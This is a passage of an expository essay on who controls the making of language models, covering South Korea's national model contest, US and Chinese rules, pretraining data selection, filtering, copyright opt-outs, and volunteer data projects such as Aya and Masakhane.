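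Publishing weights doesn't by itself bring a developer under these rules. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there. The standard is formally a recommendation, as the T in its number indicates, but regulators can use it to assess services. A company that builds a public chatbot in China on downloaded weights has to make sure the chatbot complies.

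The rules can still shape an open-weight model indirectly. A Chinese company that runs a public chatbot and also publishes its weights has little reason to train a separate version for foreigners. People who download the model can retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse, but it is harder for them to replace text that the company left out of pretraining.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

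South Korea's government chooses among competing teams. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched its national foundation-model project in June 2025 and initially selected five teams (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The goal was to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Teams that survive each round get computing power from the state, worth about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team over six months in the latest round.

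The ministry scores each team out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert review and 25 for users' ratings. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) explains that the ministry also lets teams use open-source tools but requires them to train their models from newly initialised weights, so that they don't start from what another developer's model has learned. In the first round, LG AI Research came top with 90.2 points, and the ministry removed the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. Only NC AI's team would have been removed on scores alone, according to Asia Business Daily. Naver Cloud's team was removed because its entry used ready-made components for processing images and sound.

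This rule reflects a political judgement about independence. Naver's components carried no licence restrictions, and its model had passed the benchmark stage. SEA-LION's team, which also works for a government, started from other developers' weights because the leading models had grown so much that full pretraining was impractical with the text it could legally use. The second and third versions of SEA-LION would have been ineligible under South Korea's rule.

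The ministry had planned to eliminate one team and keep four, but it eliminated two. It then reopened the contest to fill the fourth place, as Digital Today's *Govt launches repechage for sovereign AI foundation model project after first review* describes. Naver declined to reapply, and a start-up called Motif Technologies won the place. In the second round, Motif's model scored highest on the benchmarks but finished last overall.

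The ministry at first withheld the teams' full scores, citing possible harm to the companies. Motif filed an objection and asked for more detail, the other teams agreed to disclosure, and on 27 August 2026 the ministry published the results. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, a report on the Korean news site iNews24, listed them:

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
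|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif complained that the scoring formula had shrunk its lead over LG. Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif's model scored 47 and LG's scored 31 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but that this 16-point gap became about 4 points in the contest. That is the expected result, because the index counted for 25 of the contest's 100 points, and a quarter of 16 is 4.

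The most important decision was how much weight to give the benchmarks. If they had counted for more than about 55 points instead of 40, with the rest split between experts and users in the same proportion, Motif would have overtaken LG, which would have been eliminated. No experiment can show which weight is correct, because that depends on whether the country wants the most capable model or the one that businesses and public bodies find easiest to use. The ministry said it gave substantial weight to practical use.

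The National Information Society Agency, a public agency, supplied some of the benchmarks for the tests. Digital Today reported that the ministry discussed the first-round criteria with the five competing teams. The ministry said it had also settled the second-round criteria in talks with the teams, none of which objected to the final version. Motif had therefore accepted the scoring weights before it lost. It still had a fair complaint about the expert review, because the ministry hadn't explained the experts' scores or said whether users knew which company's model they were rating.

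The remaining companies also have a say in the next round's criteria. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*, reported that an employee of one of them wanted the benchmarks to count for less, because even a fairly small model can raise its score by concentrating on a particular test. The worry is reasonable, and an American data company had reportedly offered competitors material for this purpose, though Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation. But all three remaining teams had scored below Motif on the benchmarks, so they also stood to gain from the change.

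Academics were also concerned about who writes the tests. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, argued that an outside index should be a simple pass mark or count for 20 to 30 percent at most. He warned that public money would otherwise go towards climbing a foreign leaderboard (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). The second round gave the outside index 25 points, which was already within his limit.

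Ordinary citizens had a small role. In the first round, the users were 49 people with AI expertise, including start-up founders. For the second, the ministry added a public panel, drawing 200 people at random from about 1,400 applicants. After checks for conflicts of interest, 185 completed the ratings, and their scores counted for 10 of the 100 points. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, told a reporter that the panel had not affected which teams were eliminated, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

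The government has also changed its mind about the contest's aims, which the ministry could revise on its own even after the teams had agreed to compete under them. In September 2026 the ministry was reviewing whether to hold the final round, but it then confirmed that it would, with two finalists due in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). A separate programme for more advanced models, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), is due to start in March. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that anyone will choose the contest's winning models if the new programme produces something better.

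### The American order on ideological neutrality

The US government has set conditions on the language models that federal agencies buy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which sets two principles for these models. They should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. They should also be ideologically neutral, which the order defines partly by rejecting "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

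Agencies enforce the principles through contracts. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model. Under the order, companies can show compliance by disclosing information such as their instructions to the model and test results, and they generally don't have to hand over weights.

On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that turned the order's policy into terms for federal contracts, and it gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Under the guidance, agencies should get basic documents about a model, including its acceptable-use policy, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

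The order doesn't apply to what companies sell to other customers. A developer could keep a separate version for the government, but maintaining two versions costs money, and a large customer's preferences may still shape the product everyone uses. The effect on open-weight models is less certain because an agency that downloads one for free may have no supplier to hold to a contract.

Defining neutrality is itself a value judgment. People who consider diversity policies a matter of basic fairness won't see a rule as neutral if it calls those policies a dogma. A later president could keep the same purchasing mechanism and name a different dogma.

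### Does an elected government speak for the public?

Elected governments have a mandate that companies and volunteer groups lack. Voters can remove a government, and legislators can question its ministers in public. In October 2026, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had to defend the contest at the National Assembly's annual audit. Motif's objection also went through a formal procedure that required a decision within 15 days. Nobody outside Meta can demand a similar hearing on how the company trains Llama or Muse.

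Governments can also serve people the market neglects. A public body can decide, for example, that speakers of Lao or Maltese deserve a usable model, whatever it costs per person.

A general election gives voters almost no control over particular choices. Someone who votes for a party because of its tax policy hasn't expressed a view on how much Brazilian text belongs in Amália. Much of the authority then passes to unelected people. Swiss researchers defined success for Apertus, and South Korean officials negotiated the tests with the competing companies. The American order didn't need a vote in Congress.

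Some of a model's users cannot vote in the country that pays for it. SEA-LION covers Khmer, Lao and Burmese, but most speakers of those languages have no vote in Singapore, which funds the model. Involving other countries in development can partly make up for this. Lu and colleagues report that partners in Thailand and Indonesia helped to build SEA-LION's data and train versions of the model, which gave them influence they could not have had through Singapore's elections.

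Political control is most dangerous when a government decides what a model may output about that government. China does this openly through its rules. The American order is much narrower, because it covers only what agencies buy and leaves companies free to sell other models, but it also gives the executive power to define acceptable opinion. Elections are a weaker safeguard here than for spending, because a model whose output favours the party in power could influence the voters who are supposed to hold that party to account.

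An elected government's involvement therefore gives a decision democratic authority, which can justify it, but the public participates only if people outside the government also have a say. South Korea's panel came closest to public participation, because its members voted and their scores counted. But they voted on finished models, after officials and companies had chosen the criteria, much as the New Haven residents voted on a clinic they hadn't helped to plan. The 185 members would have had more power if the ministry had asked them, before the teams started work, how many points usefulness should be worth.

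## How the pretraining text is chosen and filtered

A document enters a pretraining corpus only if a team picks its source, gives its language a share of the corpus, and doesn't filter it out for low quality or toxicity. Its owner may also be able to have it removed. The people who make these four decisions have lasting influence, because adding omitted text later is expensive, and it is hard to make a trained model unlearn text that should have been excluded.

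### Who picks the sources

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of billions of web pages. A team can download it without asking anyone which websites to include. BigScience wanted people to choose the sources instead, and started by choosing languages. McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues explain in *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* that the project aimed for geographic spread but also relied on the languages its members knew well. It settled on 12 human languages or language groups, plus programming languages. The list included Basque, Catalan and Vietnamese but not German, Russian or Japanese. It makes sense to avoid text that nobody on the project can read, but this meant a language could be included only if someone on the project knew it.

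Between October and December 2021, BigScience held online hackathons of one to six hours to find sources. It ran some with regional groups, such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and LatinX in AI. Anyone could join and fill in a form describing a newspaper, a radio station, a book collection or an existing dataset. The form had fields for who owned the source, where the people who produced it lived, what its licence allowed and whether it was likely to contain personal information. If the licence was unclear, the participant had to judge whether training on the material would respect the wishes of its creators and owners.

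Forty-one people submitted sources. Of the eleven who later answered a survey, four lived in Spain, including three in the Basque Country. The resulting catalogue had 252 entries, with at least 21 for each group of languages. Other participants listed Arabic datasets and proposed 456 websites to widen the geographic range of the English, Spanish and Chinese text.

The finished corpus, ROOTS, holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues report in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that 62 percent of it came from sources that participants had selected and documented. The other 38 percent came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of Common Crawl pages. The team added OSCAR partly to keep BLOOM comparable with earlier models, which had relied heavily on such text. The team was also about a third short of the text it needed to make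 the best use of its computing time, so the size of the computing grant limited how much of the corpus the volunteers could choose by hand.

Some features of the corpus were accidental. A bug restricted the GitHub code to files under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code on the same terms. Programmers disagree strongly about that licence, but BigScience had not chosen to favour it.

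Ai2 staff chose the sources for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. According to the Olmo 3 technical report, 76 percent of its 5.9 trillion tokens come from Common Crawl, 14 percent from academic PDFs and 7 percent from code. Ai2 considered a source for pretraining only if it could supply enough text to affect a model at that scale, and saved small but valuable sources for a later stage of training. Under this rule, even good material from a local archive or a small publisher would have little chance of getting into the main corpus.

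The Apertus team mostly combined web datasets that others had built, especially Hugging Face's FineWeb and FineWeb-2. This is now common. Marin, another open project, started from 152 open datasets with 25 trillion tokens for a recent large model. Held (2026) notes in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that most of the volume came from a handful of labs. FineMath, a Hugging Face collection of mathematical web pages, is in Dolma 3, Apertus and the European model Prelude. Reusing datasets saves small teams a lot of work, but it also gives a few people at those labs influence over models they have no other part in.

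### How Meta approved the use of pirated books

When Meta published the first Llama model in 2023, it listed the sources of its training data, including Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. It gave far less detail about later versions. Much of what outsiders know about the books used to train Llama 3 comes from Kadrey v. Meta, a lawsuit that 13 authors brought in federal court in California.

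The court record shows that Meta first considered paying for books, and employees discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Staff had also downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a site that offers pirated copies. Some were uneasy, and one engineer wrote that downloading pirated files on a company laptop didn't feel right. In spring 2023 employees took the question to Mark Zuckerberg, and Meta dropped licensing and decided to use the pirated copies. A manager later wrote that, after the question reached Zuckerberg, the generative AI team had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3. The conditions included removing files clearly marked as pirated and not disclosing that Meta had used LibGen.

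Meta's employees made the proposal and its leadership approved it. The authors couldn't object because they didn't know about it. The reasons became public only because the lawsuit forced Meta to hand over internal documents. Outsiders normally have no way to find out how a company chose its training text.

On 25 June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training of Llama on 13 authors' books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that it harmed the market for their work. But he wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that these authors had lost because they made the wrong arguments. The ruling bound only these authors, so it didn't settle whether Meta's use of other people's books was lawful.

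The ruling did not decide the authors' claim that Meta had distributed their books as well as copied them, and that part of the case continued. The authors made the claim because Meta had downloaded books with BitTorrent, software that usually sends pieces of a file to other users while it fetches the rest.

In a separate case against Anthropic, another California judge, William Alsup, ruled that training on books could be fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. The settlement compensates authors for past copying but doesn't give them a say in which books a company uses next.

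### How much text each language gets

After a team chooses its sources, it decides how much of the corpus each language will take up. The five models below show how much these shares can vary.

| Model | Language mix | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 30% English, 16% Simplified Chinese, 13% French, 11% Spanish, the rest split among other languages and code | Volunteers, through the languages and sources they chose |
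| Olmo 3 | English only, plus code | Ai2's staff |
| Llama 3 | About 8% multilingual text | Meta's staff, after experiments on small models |
| Apertus | About 40% non-English, with text in 1,811 languages | The Swiss research team |
| Prelude 9B | 80% English, mathematics and code; 20% other languages | The OpenEuroLLM consortium |

Volunteers gave BLOOM the lowest share of English in the table, but they couldn't make up for the shortage of text in African languages. ROOTS contains about 1,322 gigabytes in languages of Europe and Asia, and only 0.4 gigabytes, or roughly 0.03 percent of the total, in its group of African languages. Participants in a hackathon with Masakhane had helped identify sources, but those sources contained little text.

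The Apertus team kept languages in roughly the proportions found on the web, which favours languages whose speakers have published a lot online. For most of the training, it used a quality filter to keep the best third of the text in 20 widely used languages. It had no such filter for the other languages, so it kept a random third of their text to stop them from gaining a larger share. In the last stages, it kept only a tenth of the text in each group. The team could have kept all the text in the smaller languages, which their speakers might well have preferred. This would have roughly tripled those languages' share early on, but it would also have let in more low-quality pages.

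The OpenEuroLLM consortium released Prelude 9B on 3 December 2026. In its announcement, *Prelude 9B*, the consortium says it trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages. English, mathematics and code make up 80 percent of the corpus, which leaves 2 trillion tokens for the other 34 languages, an average of about 59 billion each, or 0.6 percent of the corpus. An equal split of the whole corpus among the 35 languages would have given each about 286 billion, nearly five times as much. German and French presumably get more than the average, so languages such as Maltese and Irish probably get much less.

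The consortium's figures differ slightly. On the model's product page, OpenEuroLLM counts 36 languages and attributes the whole 80 percent to English. The announcement and the notes for an earlier version of the model include code and mathematics in that share, so English alone probably accounts for less than 80 percent.

The EU's brief let the consortium decide the size of each language's share. In its announcement, the consortium doesn't explain the 80/20 split or name the people who set it. There is a reasonable case for using so much English, because high-quality English text is plentiful and a model can apply much of what it learns from English in other languages. OpenEuroLLM reports that Prelude consistently ranks among the strongest open models it tested on multilingual benchmarks, and that it performs best in languages with a lot of text.

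*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Its developers repeated text in the smaller languages and alternated between training periods in which all languages had equal shares and periods that followed the natural distribution. They report that the model compares well with other multilingual models. Prelude's developers had similar languages to cover and were also short of text, but TildeOpen's developers made fairness between languages an explicit goal of the training schedule.

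Developers can also generate more text. In March, OpenEuroLLM (2026) announced a large synthetic dataset for languages with too little material. Prelude's sources include MultiSynt/MT, where MT probably stands for machine translation. Text translated into Maltese from American web pages can teach a model Maltese grammar and vocabulary, but it will teach the model little about Malta.

### How Ai2 chooses a mix by experiment

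Olmo 3 covers only English, but Ai2 still had to decide how much of the corpus should be about science, politics or sport, and how much should be code. Its staff used experiments to choose the mix:

1. They trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixtures of the same sources. As a rule of thumb, they trained five models for every source or topic in the mix.
2. They tested every small model on a set of tasks and measured its error in bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts the correct answer better.
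3. For each task, they fitted a formula that predicts the error from the mixture.
4. They searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted error, averaged over all tasks.

Ai2 looked for the mix of sources that minimises the average predicted error across tasks, [*f*₁(*w*) + … + *f*ₙ(*w*)] / *n*, where *w* is the list of each source's share and *f*ᵢ(*w*) is the predicted error on task *i*. It also avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times, which limited the share of small sources.

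Code rose from 1.5 percent of the available text to 6.9 percent of the final mix, and mathematical web pages rose from 0.4 to 2.6 percent. To reach those shares, Ai2 used the code about three times and the mathematics between four and five times. It left out about a third of the available text from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

This method is much better than guessing, and anyone can check it because Ai2 publishes both the data and the recipe. But the result depends on which tasks Ai2 chose. Its full suite has 43, and it used an easier part of the suite to guide the mix. Every task counts equally in the average, so a suite with ten coding tasks and one history task would shift the mix towards code. If Ai2 had added tests of local history or everyday conversation, the same procedure would probably have recommended different text. Ai2 kept four other benchmarks out of development to check that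 it hadn't tuned the model too closely to its own tests. They cover general knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, so they can reveal overfitting but not a gap in what Ai2 decided to measure.

The choice of formula also matters. *Olmix* (2026), Ai2's study of these methods, compared several kinds of formula using up to 118 small models and found that the best kind depended on the number of models. It recommends one that produced the best mixture in its tests. Such experiments can settle which formula works best, but not which abilities deserve a test. The Marin team faced the same decision in its larger experiments, which involved just over 1,000 small training runs, since Held also describes choosing the mix by predicted benchmark performance.

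### What counts as good text

Most of the web is spam, menus and copies of other pages. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after removing junk, duplicates and non-English pages. It then used a quality classifier, a small program that scores each page, to decide which of these to use more often and which to drop.

A classifier learns to recognize good text from examples. Ai2 took its positive examples from four collections. One, ELI5, contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other three consist mostly of conversations with chatbots or text that chatbots generated. The negative examples were a sample of ordinary web pages. A page therefore scores well if it resembles a helpful answer to a question. This is a sensible standard for training an assistant, but a sermon, a court notice or an oral history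 of a flood might score badly, even if it is accurate and the only record of the events.

For Llama 3, Meta wrote a description of the text it wanted, used Llama 2 to judge whether documents met it, and trained smaller classifiers on the results. Hugging Face used a similar method for FineWeb-Edu, with Llama 3 rating pages by their educational value. The Apertus team, which built its Swiss model partly to reduce dependence on American companies, used FineWeb-Edu and later text from another collection that the same classifier had filtered. The model's English training text therefore consisted largely of pages that resemble those a Meta model had rated as educational.

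The Apertus team's trials on models with 1.5 billion parameters supported its choice. Of the datasets tested, DCLM-Edu, the second of those collections, gave the largest improvement. But many standard benchmarks use questions like those in school exams, so it isn't surprising that educational pages raise the scores. The trials show that the filter helps a model do well on those tests, but not how it affects a user who wants help with a love letter or a dialect joke.

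BigScience gave fluent speakers more control. It filtered the OSCAR part of ROOTS with simple measures, such as how often a page repeated itself and how many common grammatical words it contained. Native speakers used a visual tool to see which pages each setting would remove, then chose the cutoffs for their language. The filters removed from 5 percent of documents in Basque to 49 percent in Bengali. Speakers also wrote the lists of flagged words. Laurençon and colleagues asked them to target pornographic spam instead of all words about sex, so the filter was less likely to remove pages about sexual health or gay life.

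The team put these volunteers' settings straight into the filtering code, so their choices were binding. The team also used OSCAR web text only for the 13 languages for which native speakers had supplied settings. But a few volunteers made these choices for everyone who speaks their language, and a different Bengali speaker might have kept more than half of the pages.

The Apertus team used less local judgment in filtering toxic text. They trained classifiers for nine languages on examples labelled for violence and for abuse based on race, gender, religion or disability. An example counted as harmful if it scored above zero on any of these. The team then removed the 5 percent of documents with the highest scores in each language. A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but it removes the same share of documents whether a language has very little abuse online or a lot. The team applied no toxicity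 filter to the other 1,800 or so languages, which spared their speakers mistaken removals but gave them less protection.

To filter PDFs for personal information, Ai2's technical team wrote down a clear value judgment about which types of document were meant for the public. They would keep a conference paper with its author's name and employer, but remove a bank statement with the same details. People read sample documents to work out the categories, and language models then applied them to the whole collection, removing 4.9 percent of the documents that had reached this step.

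### Filtering out hazardous biology

Filters can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. This matters especially for open-weight models, because anyone can train away their refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The team included researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

A research team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on the full corpus, and others on versions with text related to biological threats filtered out. The team used a list of technical terms to flag documents, and for some versions a classifier checked the flagged documents before any were removed. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

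The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about dangerous biology but about as well on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for as many as 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining.

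However, filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information that the researchers put in the prompt, so an attacker with a search tool could get around some of the protection. The models were also small by current standards, so the experiment can't rule out that a much larger model could work out the missing information from general biology and chemistry.

The researchers used WMDP to decide what counted as hazardous. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions that the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and a group of academics and consultants published in 2024. The questions are a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, because publishing the most dangerous facts in a test would defeat its purpose. Experts are better placed than the public to say which laboratory methods are dangerous. But the choice of what to treat as hazardous also affects people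 who study vaccines or track outbreaks, and good results on "unrelated" tasks don't show that the model is still useful to them. The research team made a value judgment about how much less useful the model could be to a virologist in order to make an attack harder, and nobody outside the team had a say in it.

### BigScience's plan for removing text

BigScience's data governance group designed a detailed way for people to control their text after a project had collected it. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed a chain of contracts. A newspaper or archive would supply text to a host, preferably in a country with similar laws, and the host would supply it to model developers. Each contract would include the restrictions from the previous one.

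If people found their private information or copyrighted work in the data without their consent, the host would have to delete it. Developers would not be allowed to share copies, and the host could require them to fetch a new version after a fixed period, so that they didn't keep using deleted text. The group recognised that these deletions would make research harder to repeat, because scientists who want to check an experiment need exactly the same text.

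A data stewardship organisation would bring together data owners and hosts, developers, lawyers and advocacy groups. It would offer standard contracts to those who couldn't write their own, but would not be a party to the contracts. Under this plan, owners and hosts would have a binding say because they could refuse to sign, while the organisation would mainly be a place for discussion. People who speak a language but own none of the text in it would depend on advocates to represent them.

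BigScience had a much simpler arrangement in place when it published ROOTS. Volunteers gathered the datasets in one area of Hugging Face's website, where the project could control access. The project released a large part of the corpus to people who committed to its ethical charter, and was still working out terms that would suit each source. For the websites that participants had suggested, the team took pages from Common Crawl's archive, which didn't require agreements with the websites, so most of their owners had no contract through which to set conditions. If a host deletes a page from ROOTS today, BLOOM will still have been trained on it.

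### How Apertus applied opt-outs to old text

Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid. Crawlers normally check the file when they visit, so a page that Common Crawl collected in 2015 can remain in datasets even if the owner has since blocked AI companies. Few owners had heard of language models in 2015, so their lack of objection then is weak evidence of what they want now.

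The Apertus team applied recent robots.txt opt-outs to older pages. It collected the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language and million non-English websites that contributed the most text. If a site blocked any of the main AI crawlers, the team removed its pages for the whole period from 2013 to 2024. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the tokens in other languages. Website owners who blocked these crawlers therefore helped decide what went into the corpus, though none of them had any contact with the team.

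The team also decided to treat a website's text as available by default if the site was offline or had no robots.txt file. This keeps a lot of useful material, but it treats silence as consent, even when the owner has died or stopped paying for the domain. Owners who added a block after January 2025 were too late for the first release.

Ai2 followed robots.txt when it crawled the web for academic PDFs, and it used a named crawler that site owners could recognise and block. In Europe, Meta gave adult users of Facebook and Instagram a form to object before it began training on their public posts in May 2025. Users could withdraw their own posts but had no equivalent control over other people's posts about them.

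### BigCode's tool for programmers

Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow ran BigCode, the successor to BigScience. BigCode collected openly licensed code from GitHub in a dataset called The Stack and let programmers opt out. They could enter their GitHub username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack?", see which of their projects were in the dataset and ask BigCode to remove them.

Programmers who object to AI training can't use robots.txt to keep their GitHub code out of it, because GitHub's owner, Microsoft, controls the site's robots.txt file. BigCode let them opt out directly. It announced its next training run in advance and set a deadline of 20 November 2023 for requests. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that 91 users and organisations opted out by then, and that the team removed 1,561 of their projects, containing 22,066 files.

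GitHub had more than 100 million users at the time, so this was a tiny number of requests. Perhaps most programmers who had published code under a permissive licence were happy for others to train on it, but it is at least as likely that most had never heard of the tool, so low use of an opt-out is poor evidence of consent. A better test would be to tell a random sample of programmers that their code is in the dataset and see how many want it removed.

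### What European law requires

The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, which means analysing it by computer. Owners can opt out by reserving their rights, and for works online they should do so in machine-readable form. Research organisations, libraries and museums that mine text for scientific research have a separate exception that owners can't opt out of. An author's objection may therefore bind a company but not a university that wants to use the same book.

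Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers who put general-purpose models on the European market to adopt a policy for respecting copyright, including those reservations, and to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these two duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from these duties.

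In the summary, developers must name the main public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of the websites they scraped, ranked by amount of text. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 websites, whichever is fewer. *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenEuroLLM published its summary alongside the new model. Once OpenEuroLLM finishes releasing the training data, outsiders will be able to check far more than the summary allows.

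For a closed corpus, the summary may be all they get. A newspaper can use it to check whether its website was a major source, but it isn't detailed enough for a novelist to check for a particular book. The law also doesn't require the developer to explain why it chose one source over another. The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 goes somewhat further by committing signatories to follow robots.txt, but Meta refused to sign it.

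### Who cannot use an opt-out

Opt-outs work best for people who run a website, know that AI companies want their text and can edit a technical file. They do much less for people who write on sites they don't control, such as a forum user, a freelance journalist or a patient who described an illness in a comment. These writers depend on the site's owner, who may prefer to sell the text. The owner can also block crawlers even if the writer would gladly contribute.

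Removing text by owner or web address misses copies held elsewhere unless the developer also searches for matching passages. A novelist can block every AI crawler from a personal website, but the block has no effect on a pirated copy of the novel in LibGen. A programmer can withdraw a project from The Stack, but copies of its code may remain in other people's projects.

Some people have no text to withdraw but still have an interest in what the corpus contains. Members of a minority may object to how others write about them, but they have no right to remove those pages unless the text breaks a law or reveals private information. An opt-out also can't help speakers of Maltese or a Niger-Congo language who think a model has learned too little from their language, because withdrawing their own writing would leave the model with even less to learn from.

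## What volunteers give and what they decide

Volunteers can supply material that developers can't get from a web crawl, such as speech in a language with few websites or a native speaker's judgement of whether a phrase is insulting. Developers who need this material depend on volunteers' goodwill. Volunteers could therefore in principle bargain for a say in how developers use it, but few schemes offer them one.

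| Scheme | What people supply | What they decide | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, from Cohere's nonprofit arm | Example prompts and answers in 65 languages | What to write, and how to organise work on their language | Anyone may use the dataset, including companies |
| Bielik Guard, from the foundation behind Poland's Bielik models | More than 60,000 ratings of possibly harmful texts | How to rate each text | The developers, who publish the finished classifiers |
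| Masakhane, a network of African language researchers | Translations, datasets and research | Which languages and problems to work on | The network, which works as an open-source project |
| Bhasha Daan, from India's government | Speech, transcripts, translations and image labels | Which tasks to do | The government's language programme |
| Lumo feedback, from the Swiss company Proton | Feedback on Apertus's answers | Whether to send it | The Apertus team |
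| Rongo, an app from New Zealand's Te Hiku Media | Recordings of spoken Māori | Whether to share them | Te Hiku Media, as guardian |

### Aya's volunteers shaped the dataset but not the model

Aya's organisers started with 101 languages, all covered by mT5, an existing Google model. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered to help. Volunteers wrote prompts and answers from scratch, corrected existing ones and rated each other's work. Language Ambassadors, who were also volunteers, led the work on particular languages and could take on the role at any point in the year-long project. The Telugu ambassador told a newspaper that the group had included as many Sathakams, a traditional form of Telugu poetry, as it could find.

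Wolof, a West African language, wasn't on the original list, but volunteers contributed so much of it that the organisers added it to the dataset. Some listed languages received too little material to be included. The volunteers therefore helped determine which 65 languages the dataset covered.

The volunteers had less influence over the model that Cohere's researchers were building at the same time. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the researchers had to leave Wolof out of the training. This was probably because they built on mT5, which didn't cover Wolof. The choice of mT5 was technically reasonable, since Linåker and colleagues found that the team had picked it for its broad language coverage. But it meant that Wolof speakers could add their language to the dataset without getting it into the model.

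Volunteers also challenged the coordinators' assumptions about which varieties were languages and which were dialects. They could argue their case in open monthly meetings and on Discord, while Cohere's team set the project's structure, pace and deadlines.

The organisers released the dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and can't be revoked for people who keep to its terms. A group of Wolof speakers can use the data to train a different model, but no volunteer can stop a company from selling a service trained on their examples.

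### Bielik's volunteers rated texts but didn't set the rules

The Polish volunteers had a narrower task. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes two small classifiers that flag harmful text in Polish. They are separate from the Bielik language models, whose founders make the main training decisions. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts from anonymised user prompts and social media.

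The developers sorted harmful content into five categories: hate and aggression, vulgar language, sexual content, crime, and self-harm. They left out disinformation, partly because judging it requires factual knowledge that can change. A volunteer who considered disinformation the most serious danger could not express that view through the ratings.

Within those categories, the ratings directly affected the classifiers, which the developers trained on the percentage of volunteers who had put a text in each category. The classifiers therefore learned to treat a text that 66 percent called hateful differently from one that everybody called hateful. This preserved minority opinions that a simple majority vote would have hidden, although experts also checked controversial cases.

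The developers still had to decide what score a text needs before the classifier flags it. The first version flagged too much text about crime, so they changed the threshold but not the volunteers' ratings or the training procedure. On real user prompts, the smaller classifier's false alarm rate fell from 1.20 to 0.63 percent. But on a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, almost all about crime, the share it caught fell from 70 to 56 percent. The volunteers had no vote on how to weigh false alarms against missed toxic prompts. Businesses and others who use the classifiers can set their own thresholds.

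### African researchers and Indian donors

Masakhane gives participants more control because they run the research themselves. It began at a 2019 machine-learning conference as an effort to improve machine translation for African languages. *Masakhane* (2020) lists the symbol ∀ ("for all" in mathematics) as first author to represent the whole community, followed by the other names in random order.

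One member told Linåker and colleagues that African universities often couldn't afford existing datasets in African languages, so the network decided to create its own. Here, the people who did the work had also identified the problem. In return, the network taught newcomers to write programs, train models and publish papers, and several went on to graduate study abroad.

But people other than Masakhane's researchers also have an interest in African languages. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) praises the project but suggests that researchers and communities should first discuss what the research is for. A farmer who speaks Wolof may care more about voice services than translation, and has less chance to say so than a computer scientist who joins the network.

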